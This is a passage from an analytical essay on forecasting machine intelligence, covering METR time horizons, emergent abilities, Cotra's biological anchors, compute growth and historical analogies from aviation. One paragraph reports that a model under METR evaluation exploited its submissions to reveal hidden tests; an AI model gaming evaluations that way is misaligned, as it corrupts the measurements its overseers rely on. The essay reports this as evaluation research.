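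*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, says the models OpenAI and Anthropic released on the day of the preprint were "effectively debunking the paper in real time". That slightly overstates how quickly the evidence arrived, because METR didn't add time horizons for the new models until 20 February. Astral Codex Ten ranks the preprint first in a mock hall of fame for forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early.

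Ge and colleagues were more careful than the mockery suggests. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and concluded that the increase was "plateauing or possibly linear". It is fair to judge them on that conclusion. Their point about fragility has held up better, since the seven-month trend did turn out to be wrong, though growth was faster than the trend rather than slower.

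The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and the plateau it predicts comes after that date. Both forecasts were too low for the models released in spring 2026.

### Above sixteen hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. That range spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at one doubling every 129 days.

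Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested on its standard setup. METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model exploiting its submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of growth on the recent trend.

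METR added Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026, four weeks before the two-part model predicted that reasoning gains would bend. METR's task suite had therefore reached its limit just before anyone could use it to test that prediction.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the test. METR added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. That counts against a plateau on work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

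OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March 2026 agents working on the company's own research completed 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because they did better on tasks twice as long, the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Naam finds that the length of tasks the agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

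All of these measures still trend upward after the change of method, but their slopes have changed. The upward trend means less for METR's chart of the best horizon so far, which can level off but never fall. A forecast date depends heavily on the slope. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings, which would take 3.7 years at one doubling every 196 days, 2.5 years at 129 days, and 1.7 years at 89 days.

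## Why a point on a curve need not mark an event

Even if time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, a forecaster still has to decide which horizon would amount to machine intelligence, and people who use the trend have chosen different ones. Sarma and colleagues used tasks that take a person a week. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), predicted that within five years, if its results carried over to real work, AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Weeks and months are natural units of human work, but neither figure comes from a theory of what machine intelligence requires.

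### Perplexity and what a model can do

The same problem affects perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability, p, to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and

perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better.

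*If Anyone Builds It* argues that, as with chess, the only way to find out at what perplexity an AI becomes able to kill everyone is to run the AI. Better algorithms may also make the graph irrelevant before perplexity reaches that level.

Experiments support much of this. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9.

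Scores on those four tests did not improve as perplexity fell from 12 to 10, and the start of improvement at 9 could not have been predicted from those scores. Du and colleagues found the threshold by testing models they had already trained. It also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so another developer could not assume the same number applies.

Still, the link between perplexity and ability is not arbitrary. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal perplexity, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. So *If Anyone Builds It* is right that people have to run a model to find out what it can do, but what they learn should then apply to other models trained on the same data.

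Comparisons between models trained on different data are much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that measuring perplexity on a different sample of text could change which training data seemed to produce the better model. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse as perplexity improved.

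### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

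One case bears on whether AI needs a new paradigm. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computation. The developers' suspicion that the task needed a different method was reasonable but wrong, since more computation was enough.

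Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which Shah and colleagues later accepted as the cause in some cases. For an answer of n tokens, roughly

chance of a correct answer = pⁿ = 1 / (perplexity on the answer)ⁿ

For a five-token answer, cutting the perplexity per token from 4 to 2 raises the score only from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent, but cutting it again to 1.1 raises the score to 62 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's gains in arithmetic appeared gradual instead of sudden. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

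This explains why a score can jump, but it doesn't tell a forecaster when. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on their tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat, and said that this did not let them predict when accuracy would rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces the problem to a smooth score and a pass mark. If the score at scale s is a log s + b, and the pass mark is τ, the ability appears at

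s = e^((τ − b) / a)

Past data can supply a and b, but not τ for a test that no model has passed. Machine intelligence is also pass/fail, since it means being able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

Later research has also found jumps that better scoring doesn't remove. Du and colleagues saw the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, a measure that can change by any amount. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

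Schaeffer himself found that smooth scoring is not enough to make abilities predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, he, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests. On one science exam, the probability of the right answer, out of everything the model might write, closely followed computing power for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, that share fell to 40 per cent. With more computing power, the probability of the right answer might rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent, so the model starts getting the question wrong. To predict the model's score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

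Chance also affects the size at which an ability appears, at least in small models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models to add long numbers from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and a group that couldn't. The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

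Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of up to 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different points in different training runs, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump produced most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average. If large models behave the same way, even a perfect forecast of scale would give only the probability that a model has a given ability.

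Forecasters have made some progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for a standard curve. Because it uses the model's accuracy from earlier in training, it is best suited to abilities that have begun to appear. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a way to look further ahead, in which researchers give smaller models extra training on a task and measure how far this moves the threshold at which the ability appears. This method is an exception to the claim that people can only discover an AI's abilities by running it, but somebody still has to know which task to test.

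### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Time horizons are measured in familiar units, such as a day's work. But each doubling on METR's chart is an equal step in ability only if tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating the time humans need for a task to that difficulty. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, by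 all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of the systems' underlying ability and plotted them directly, the result almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where its labels in hours are misleading. Their finding also makes the past year look more impressive, because the leading horizon rose from one hour to twelve after AI systems had left the easy stretch.

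Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship will continue for tasks longer than those METR now has. Difficulty could flatten again, so that systems progress quickly from tasks that take days to tasks that take months, or it could rise more steeply.

### What a wrong threshold costs

People who extrapolate the trend can reply that the exact threshold hardly matters on a fast exponential, as in the invented case, where a tenfold error cost only 3.3 years. In general, an error of a factor of k moves the date by

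doubling time × log₂ k

Here are the waits from a horizon of 16 hours if the horizon doubles every four months (close to the recent pace) or every seven months (the pace METR first reported).

| Threshold | Hours | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 40 | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month | 167 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
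| Working year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Forty-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

If one forecaster thinks machine intelligence needs a month-long horizon and another thinks it needs a year-long one, their thresholds differ by a factor of twelve, but their predicted dates differ by only 14 months at the faster pace of one doubling every four months. METR made this argument when it announced the measure, saying that a tenfold error in its measurements would move the arrival of a capability by only about two years. At the faster pace, the same error would move it by 13 months.

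The same calculation makes measurement error look less alarming. METR (2026) gives an early time-horizon estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That elevenfold range amounts to 14 months of progress.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that forecasts are worthless because nobody knows the exact threshold. But it assumes a constant doubling time, which Nguyen and Fithian's work gives reason to doubt. If each doubling beyond 16 hours required twice as much improvement in underlying ability as earlier doublings did, and ability kept improving at its old rate, the year-long horizon would be 56 months away instead of 28.

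### Abilities that are not on the curve

The reply fails altogether when machine intelligence needs an ability that the curve doesn't measure. If AI systems cannot do something at all today, their level is zero, and no number of doublings will raise it to the threshold.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) says the main weakness of extrapolation is that it works poorly for tasks that AI systems can't do or do very badly. He thinks it is often the more reliable method for tasks they already do at some minimal level. He says that AI systems at the time would have scored very poorly on any good test of robotics or remote office work, and that a straight line through such scores might put success decades or centuries away. He would not trust that date, because scores on past benchmarks did not rise in straight lines.

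His best illustration is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Ng wasn't making a forecast, but his table shows which abilities somebody extrapolating in 2016 would have had data for, and none of them was among those that mattered most nine years later.

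Erdil also criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20 per cent of work, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automating 23 per cent of that work would be profitable. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks, each of which would become about 15 per cent cheaper. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that is just a better language model, but he objects to holding the list of tasks fixed for a decade.

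Erdil expects this mistake to make forecasts too cautious, and his examples support this. But a missing ability can also make a forecast too early. If machine intelligence requires several abilities, it won't arrive until the last of them does, so a curve for one necessary ability, such as software work, gives at best the earliest possible date. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found little correlation between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how well AI does on them, and that another group found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR is another sign that progress on software tasks may not carry over to work that needs judgement.

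Someone who expects AI to automate its own research can reply that software ability comes first and then produces the other abilities. This is the same bridging claim, and even extending the curve to career-long tasks would not test it.

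## Forecasting by tracking resources

Forecasters can estimate the resources needed to build machine intelligence, usually an amount of computing power, and then work out when developers will be able to afford them. They can do this even if they doubt that past gains in ability can predict when machine intelligence will arrive.

### Engines and aeroplanes

Supporters of this method often point to powered flight. In October 1903, The New York Times suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew one that December. A forecaster who had instead compared the power of engines with the power needed for flight would have made a far more accurate prediction.

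But the figures are messier than the story. Here are three machines from the period, with approximate weights that include the crew.

| Machine | Engine power | Weight | Weight per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim's steam-powered biplane, 1894 | 360 hp | 8,000 lb | 22 lb | Rose off its test track and crashed |
| Samuel Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 52 hp | 750 lb | 14 lb | Fell into the Potomac River twice |
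| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 12 hp | 745 lb | 62 lb | Flew |

The Wright Flyer had by far the least power for its weight, and it was the only one that flew under control. Engines had been powerful enough for at least nine years. The Wrights had learned how to balance and steer an aircraft, which were problems that extra power couldn't solve. They also knew how to make efficient wings and propellers, which reduced the power they needed.

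So a chart of engines would have shown that flight was possible from the 1890s, which is much more useful than "a million years", but it couldn't have picked out 1903. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says that people correctly predicted flight but not its date, and that two years beforehand some still thought it was fifty years away. (Wilbur Wright later admitted that he had been one of them.)

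### The computing power of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this approach to AI in his book *Mind Children* (1988). As Yudkowsky retells it, Moravec studied the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated from it that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive around the same time. He wasn't very worried about mistakes in the estimate, because even a hundredfold error would move the date by only about seven years.

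Moravec raised the estimate in a 1998 paper. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

The hardware arrived on time or early. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed three times that speed in 2002. A top gaming graphics card of the early 2020s comes close to 10¹⁴. Strong AI did not arrive by the first date. The second date looks more accurate because AI became far more capable in the 2020s, but developers' access to a single brain's worth of processing was not the reason.

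Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A computer performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, to do that many. Moravec's estimate was of the computing power needed to run a mind, and did not include the enormous amounts that developers now use to produce one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this in a 2020 report. She estimated when someone could afford to *train* transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

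She began with several comparisons from biology, which she called anchors. Each gives a different estimate of the computation needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up.
- The neural-network anchors start from a network about as powerful as a brain. The forecaster estimates how many adjustable parameters it would have and how many examples it would need, and from these the cost of training. The cost depends heavily on whether a useful example lasts seconds, days or years.
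- The genome anchor ties the number of parameters to the amount of information in human DNA.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. The total is above 10⁴⁰ operations, and nearly all of it comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms.

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution. The middle of the distribution was around 10³⁵ operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

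Her next step was to project what developers could afford. In simplified form,

effective computation = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find methods that need less computation to get the same result. In her 2020 draft report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of US GDP.

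The chance that training is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below that year's effective computation. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's summary of the report, puts this chance at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### Is there a fixed requirement?

Yudkowsky thinks this approach is mistaken. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of the first, but they can't graph the other two. He accepts that there will eventually be enough hardware, since the amount available is rising and the amount needed will fall as knowledge grows. But he thinks nobody can say when, because nobody can chart how the amount needed will fall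 over time.

Yudkowsky uses energy as an analogy to show why the brain is a poor guide. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that machine intelligence should arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy very differently. He suspects that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either would use it.

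Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms reduce the computing requirement over time. Yudkowsky replies by applying this assumption to the past. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, they reduced it by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. Someone with fifty times the computing power should therefore have been able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 using the techniques of 2006. He doesn't believe this, and his example is a good one because researchers in 2006 were only just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers. Some new methods reduce the computing power needed for an old task, but others make possible tasks that no realistic amount of computing power could have achieved before.

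Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. His later *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her reasoning that by the time developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new paradigm would then bring the date forward, leaving her estimate as a "soft upper bound". Cotra expected the model to give too high a probability for the near term, when shortages of data or slow safety testing might hold developers back, and too low a probability for the distant future, when they might have found an entirely different path.

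This is a much better argument than treating the brain's computation as the amount machine intelligence will require, but the bound holds only if the computation-heavy route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Lin's review of Cotra's report raises a similar problem for the evolution anchor. Although evolution produced intelligence, even a very large search is not certain to do so again. The searchers would first have to specify a range of designs that contains a workable one and that they can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that.

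Events since 2021 favour Karnofsky on this point, because larger models have far surpassed GPT-3. But developers have also changed how they train models, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also draw opposite lessons from Moravec's forecast. Yudkowsky treats the missed date as a warning about the method. Karnofsky replies that if transformative AI comes between 2025 and 2040, "2010 to 2020" was an extremely good forecast to have made in 1988, when most people would have dismissed the question. But a forecast can be fairly accurate for bad reasons, and Moravec's left out training, which turned out to be the most important use of computing power.

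### What Cotra got wrong

Scott Alexander looks back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI to check the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson. Davidson had extended Cotra's model to account for AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
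|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, despite the size of the data-centre boom. They left out the trend toward longer training runs, but about three-quarters of the total shortfall in their forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic efficiency.

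Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

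She then assumed slower progress than this, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative system. This was sensible, but she should have adjusted in the opposite direction. Alexander says later research found that measured progress varied by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet, while much more remained to be found at the frontier.

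Her adjustment explains only part of the error. Even the unadjusted figure, a halving every 16 months, is a 1.7-fold gain per year, far below the threefold gain that Epoch AI now reports, which means halving every seven and a half months. Grace's older review of six fields was consistent with halving times from 13 to 36 months, so a forecaster in 2020 who had used the entire published range would still have missed Epoch AI's rate.

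How much does this matter to the date? Here is how long it would take to gain Cotra's roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or two more or fewer, at each growth rate:

| Orders of magnitude needed | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 years | 10 years |
| 12 | 22 years | 12 years |
| 14 | 25 years | 14 years |

Starting from 2020, the middle row gives 2042 or 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.) Getting the growth rate wrong shifts the date by ten years, while making the requirement a hundred times too high or too low shifts it by two to four. This is why Alexander thinks the strange anchors, including nematodes, did little harm. He says that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days would barely change the result.

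He reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in the new numbers, and he finds this encouraging because correcting one or two inputs makes a forecast from 2020 match what people expect now. However, the new growth rates alone brought Crox's date forward only to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research. This cut of nearly four orders of magnitude rests on a rough guess. The computation requirement can therefore matter a good deal after all, if a forecaster revises it that far.

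Agreement with current opinion is also weak evidence that the corrected model is right. Machine intelligence hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check the model's 2030 forecast, and the people who hold that opinion have been watching the same trends.

Cotra used a wide distribution for the requirement but single values for several growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the model overconfident, and he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance of arrival by today's typical forecast date. If she had let the rate of algorithmic progress vary as widely as the requirement, early dates would have looked much less surprising.

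### Chips, power and money in 2026

Physical resources are still growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.)

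If shipments kept doubling every quarter, they would grow sixteenfold in a year. Two quarters at one supplier are too little evidence for that forecast, especially since part of the increase came from switching to a better chip. The growth in computation used to train leading systems, which has been four- to sixfold a year over a longer period, is a better guide.

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In September 2026, Epoch AI put its power at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses its own Ascend chips has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A given amount of computation can therefore become affordable to some buyers much earlier than to others.

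Money is the most obvious limit. Crox used an estimate that AI companies' spending on computation for training grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a company that spends $10 billion this year would spend nearly $1 trillion five years later. He thought such growth could last only until around 2030 unless AI systems were by then very close to machine intelligence. Electricity, chip production, training data and the speed of communication inside data centres also impose limits, most of which he expected to matter after 2030. The TPU shipments show no sign of these limits yet.

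If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective computation would grow about 4.3-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and each tenfold increase would take 19 months instead of 12. In practice the slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

### Another extrapolation

All of these projections extend past trends, so Cotra's forecast is itself a rate-of-change argument. Its measure is effective computation, and the anchors supply the threshold. Its rule is that spending, prices and algorithms will continue on what she called a "business-as-usual" path. Its bridging claim is that developers who can afford enough computation will turn it into transformative AI.

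The blogger Nostalgebraist made a version of this complaint. By Alexander's account, he argued that Cotra's model just elaborated on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, somebody will eventually be able to afford any finite amount, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Alexander replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when that will happen. He is right, and the forecast failed for reasons other than Moore's Law. But Nostalgebraist was also right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two growth rates that are more or less guesses, and he mentioned the rate of algorithmic progress in passing.

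Anyone who rejects trend lines because a new paradigm could break them can't consistently trust a resource forecast either. A new paradigm could change how much computation machine intelligence needs, as the Wrights' knowledge changed how much engine power an aeroplane needed. It could also change which resource is scarce.

Still, forecasters understand what drives some of these inputs much better than what drives scores on a test of ability. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, and that investment reflects informed bets by people risking their own money. They also want independent researchers to test the influential forecasting models much more rigorously than anyone has so far.

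Cotra's record fits this view. She predicted spending and hardware prices well but algorithmic progress badly. For spending and hardware, a forecaster can look at budgets, factories and plans for data centres that take years to build, but no such plans exist for algorithms. Her equation treats algorithmic efficiency as another resource, although it measures how much researchers have learned. Forecasters turned to resources because it is hard to predict what researchers will learn.

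Knowing the cause of a trend also helps a forecaster decide when to stop extending it. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil, in about 2004, why Moore's Law should keep its usual pace for decades after the arrival of human-level AI, which could work on new chips thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that this faster research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky objected that human thinking had produced Moore's Law, so the pace should change once something much faster did the thinking. METR found that help from AI explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that such a change may already have begun.

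If spending can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, developers' computation will grow unusually fast until then, and each tenfold increase will take longer afterwards. Someone who thinks that machine intelligence mainly requires more computation, but doesn't know how much, should therefore consider it more likely to arrive in any one of the next few years than in any one year of the late 2030s. That conclusion doesn't depend on choosing the right anchor, although a surge in algorithmic progress could overturn it.

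## Forecasting by progress in understanding intelligence

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about algorithms, which depend on what researchers learn. Some critics of extrapolation think forecasters should track that learning directly, by asking how close anyone is to understanding intelligence. This is appealing because someone who understood how thinking works could presumably say what a thinking machine still lacks. But forecasters need some way to tell how much people already understand and how much more they must learn to build one. Engineers and physicists in the 1930s and 1940s had something like this for the jet engine and the nuclear chain reaction.

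### The limit on propellers

Meher-Homji reports in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that the power of aircraft piston engines rose from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945. That is a doubling about every six years. Nothing in the record suggests that the piston engine was about to be replaced, but the jet engine made it essentially obsolete within a few years.

The warning came from aerodynamics. The tip of a propeller travels in a circle while the aircraft carries it forward, so its speed through the air is

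tip speed = √(v² + (πnD)²)

where v is the speed of the aircraft, D the diameter of the propeller and n the number of turns per second. Take a three-metre propeller turning 1,400 times a minute. At 360 kilometres an hour its tips move at about 242 metres per second. At 720 kilometres an hour they reach 297, which is almost the speed of sound at an altitude of ten kilometres. Near that speed, as Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, explain, shock waves form at the tips and increase drag. A stronger engine doesn't remove the problem.

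The historian Edward Constant, who wrote the standard study of the turbojet (1980), called this a presumptive anomaly. The existing technology still works, and may be improving quickly, but science implies that it will fail under some future conditions or that a very different system would do much better. This differs from Kuhn's anomalies in that engineers expect the failure but have not yet observed it.

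Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force pilot, and the German engineer Hans von Ohain both saw that very fast aircraft would need something other than a propeller. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review* dates Whittle's patents to 1930. He also knew roughly how far existing machinery fell short of what his engine needed. These are Meher-Homji's figures:

| | Existing technology | Whittle's engine |
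|---|---|---|
| Pressure ratio of the compressor | 2.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Efficiency of the compressor | 65% | 80% |
| Intensity of combustion, compared with the best boilers | 1 | 10 |

A forecaster could have followed all three and learned much more about the future of flight than from the horsepower of piston engines, but still couldn't have worked out a date. Whittle began testing an engine in April 1937. According to IMechE, the British engineers' institution, von Ohain dated his own first test to March of that year, while his employer, Ernst Heinkel, put it in September. *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) dates the first flight of a jet aircraft to 27 August 1939. The first jet airliner entered service in 1952. Meher-Homji thinks that opposition to Whittle delayed the engine by years, which a forecaster couldn't have predicted from aerodynamics.

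Two people invented the jet engine at almost the same time, but they may not have done so independently. IMechE notes that the Berlin patent office registered Whittle's patent in August 1931, and that details circulated among aeronautical companies and research establishments. If the inventions were independent, that would suggest the necessary knowledge was in place and somebody was going to use it.

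The same theory could also reassure people. In the early 1920s the physicist Edgar Buckingham studied jets for the US Army, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*. The share of a jet's power that goes into moving the aircraft is

efficiency = 2 / (1 + u/v)

where u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the aircraft. If u is 600 metres per second, the efficiency is 31 per cent at 250 miles an hour and 59 per cent at 560. Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine, and concluded that it could not compete at the speeds then in prospect. He was right about those speeds. To get a warning out of his report, a reader would have had to guess that people would soon want to fly twice as fast.

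Historians also tend to study the replacements that succeeded. Spinardi and Slayton criticize this bias and describe a replacement that didn't happen. Around 1960 the British manufacturer Handley Page proposed an all-wing airliner with a system for smoothing the flow of air over the wing, and claimed that this would halve operating costs. In the early 2000s an authoritative study still named these two ideas as the most promising aerodynamic ways to reduce aviation's effect on the climate. Engineers had foreseen a better paradigm, but airlines still use neither idea more than half a century later.

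### Fission before and after 1939

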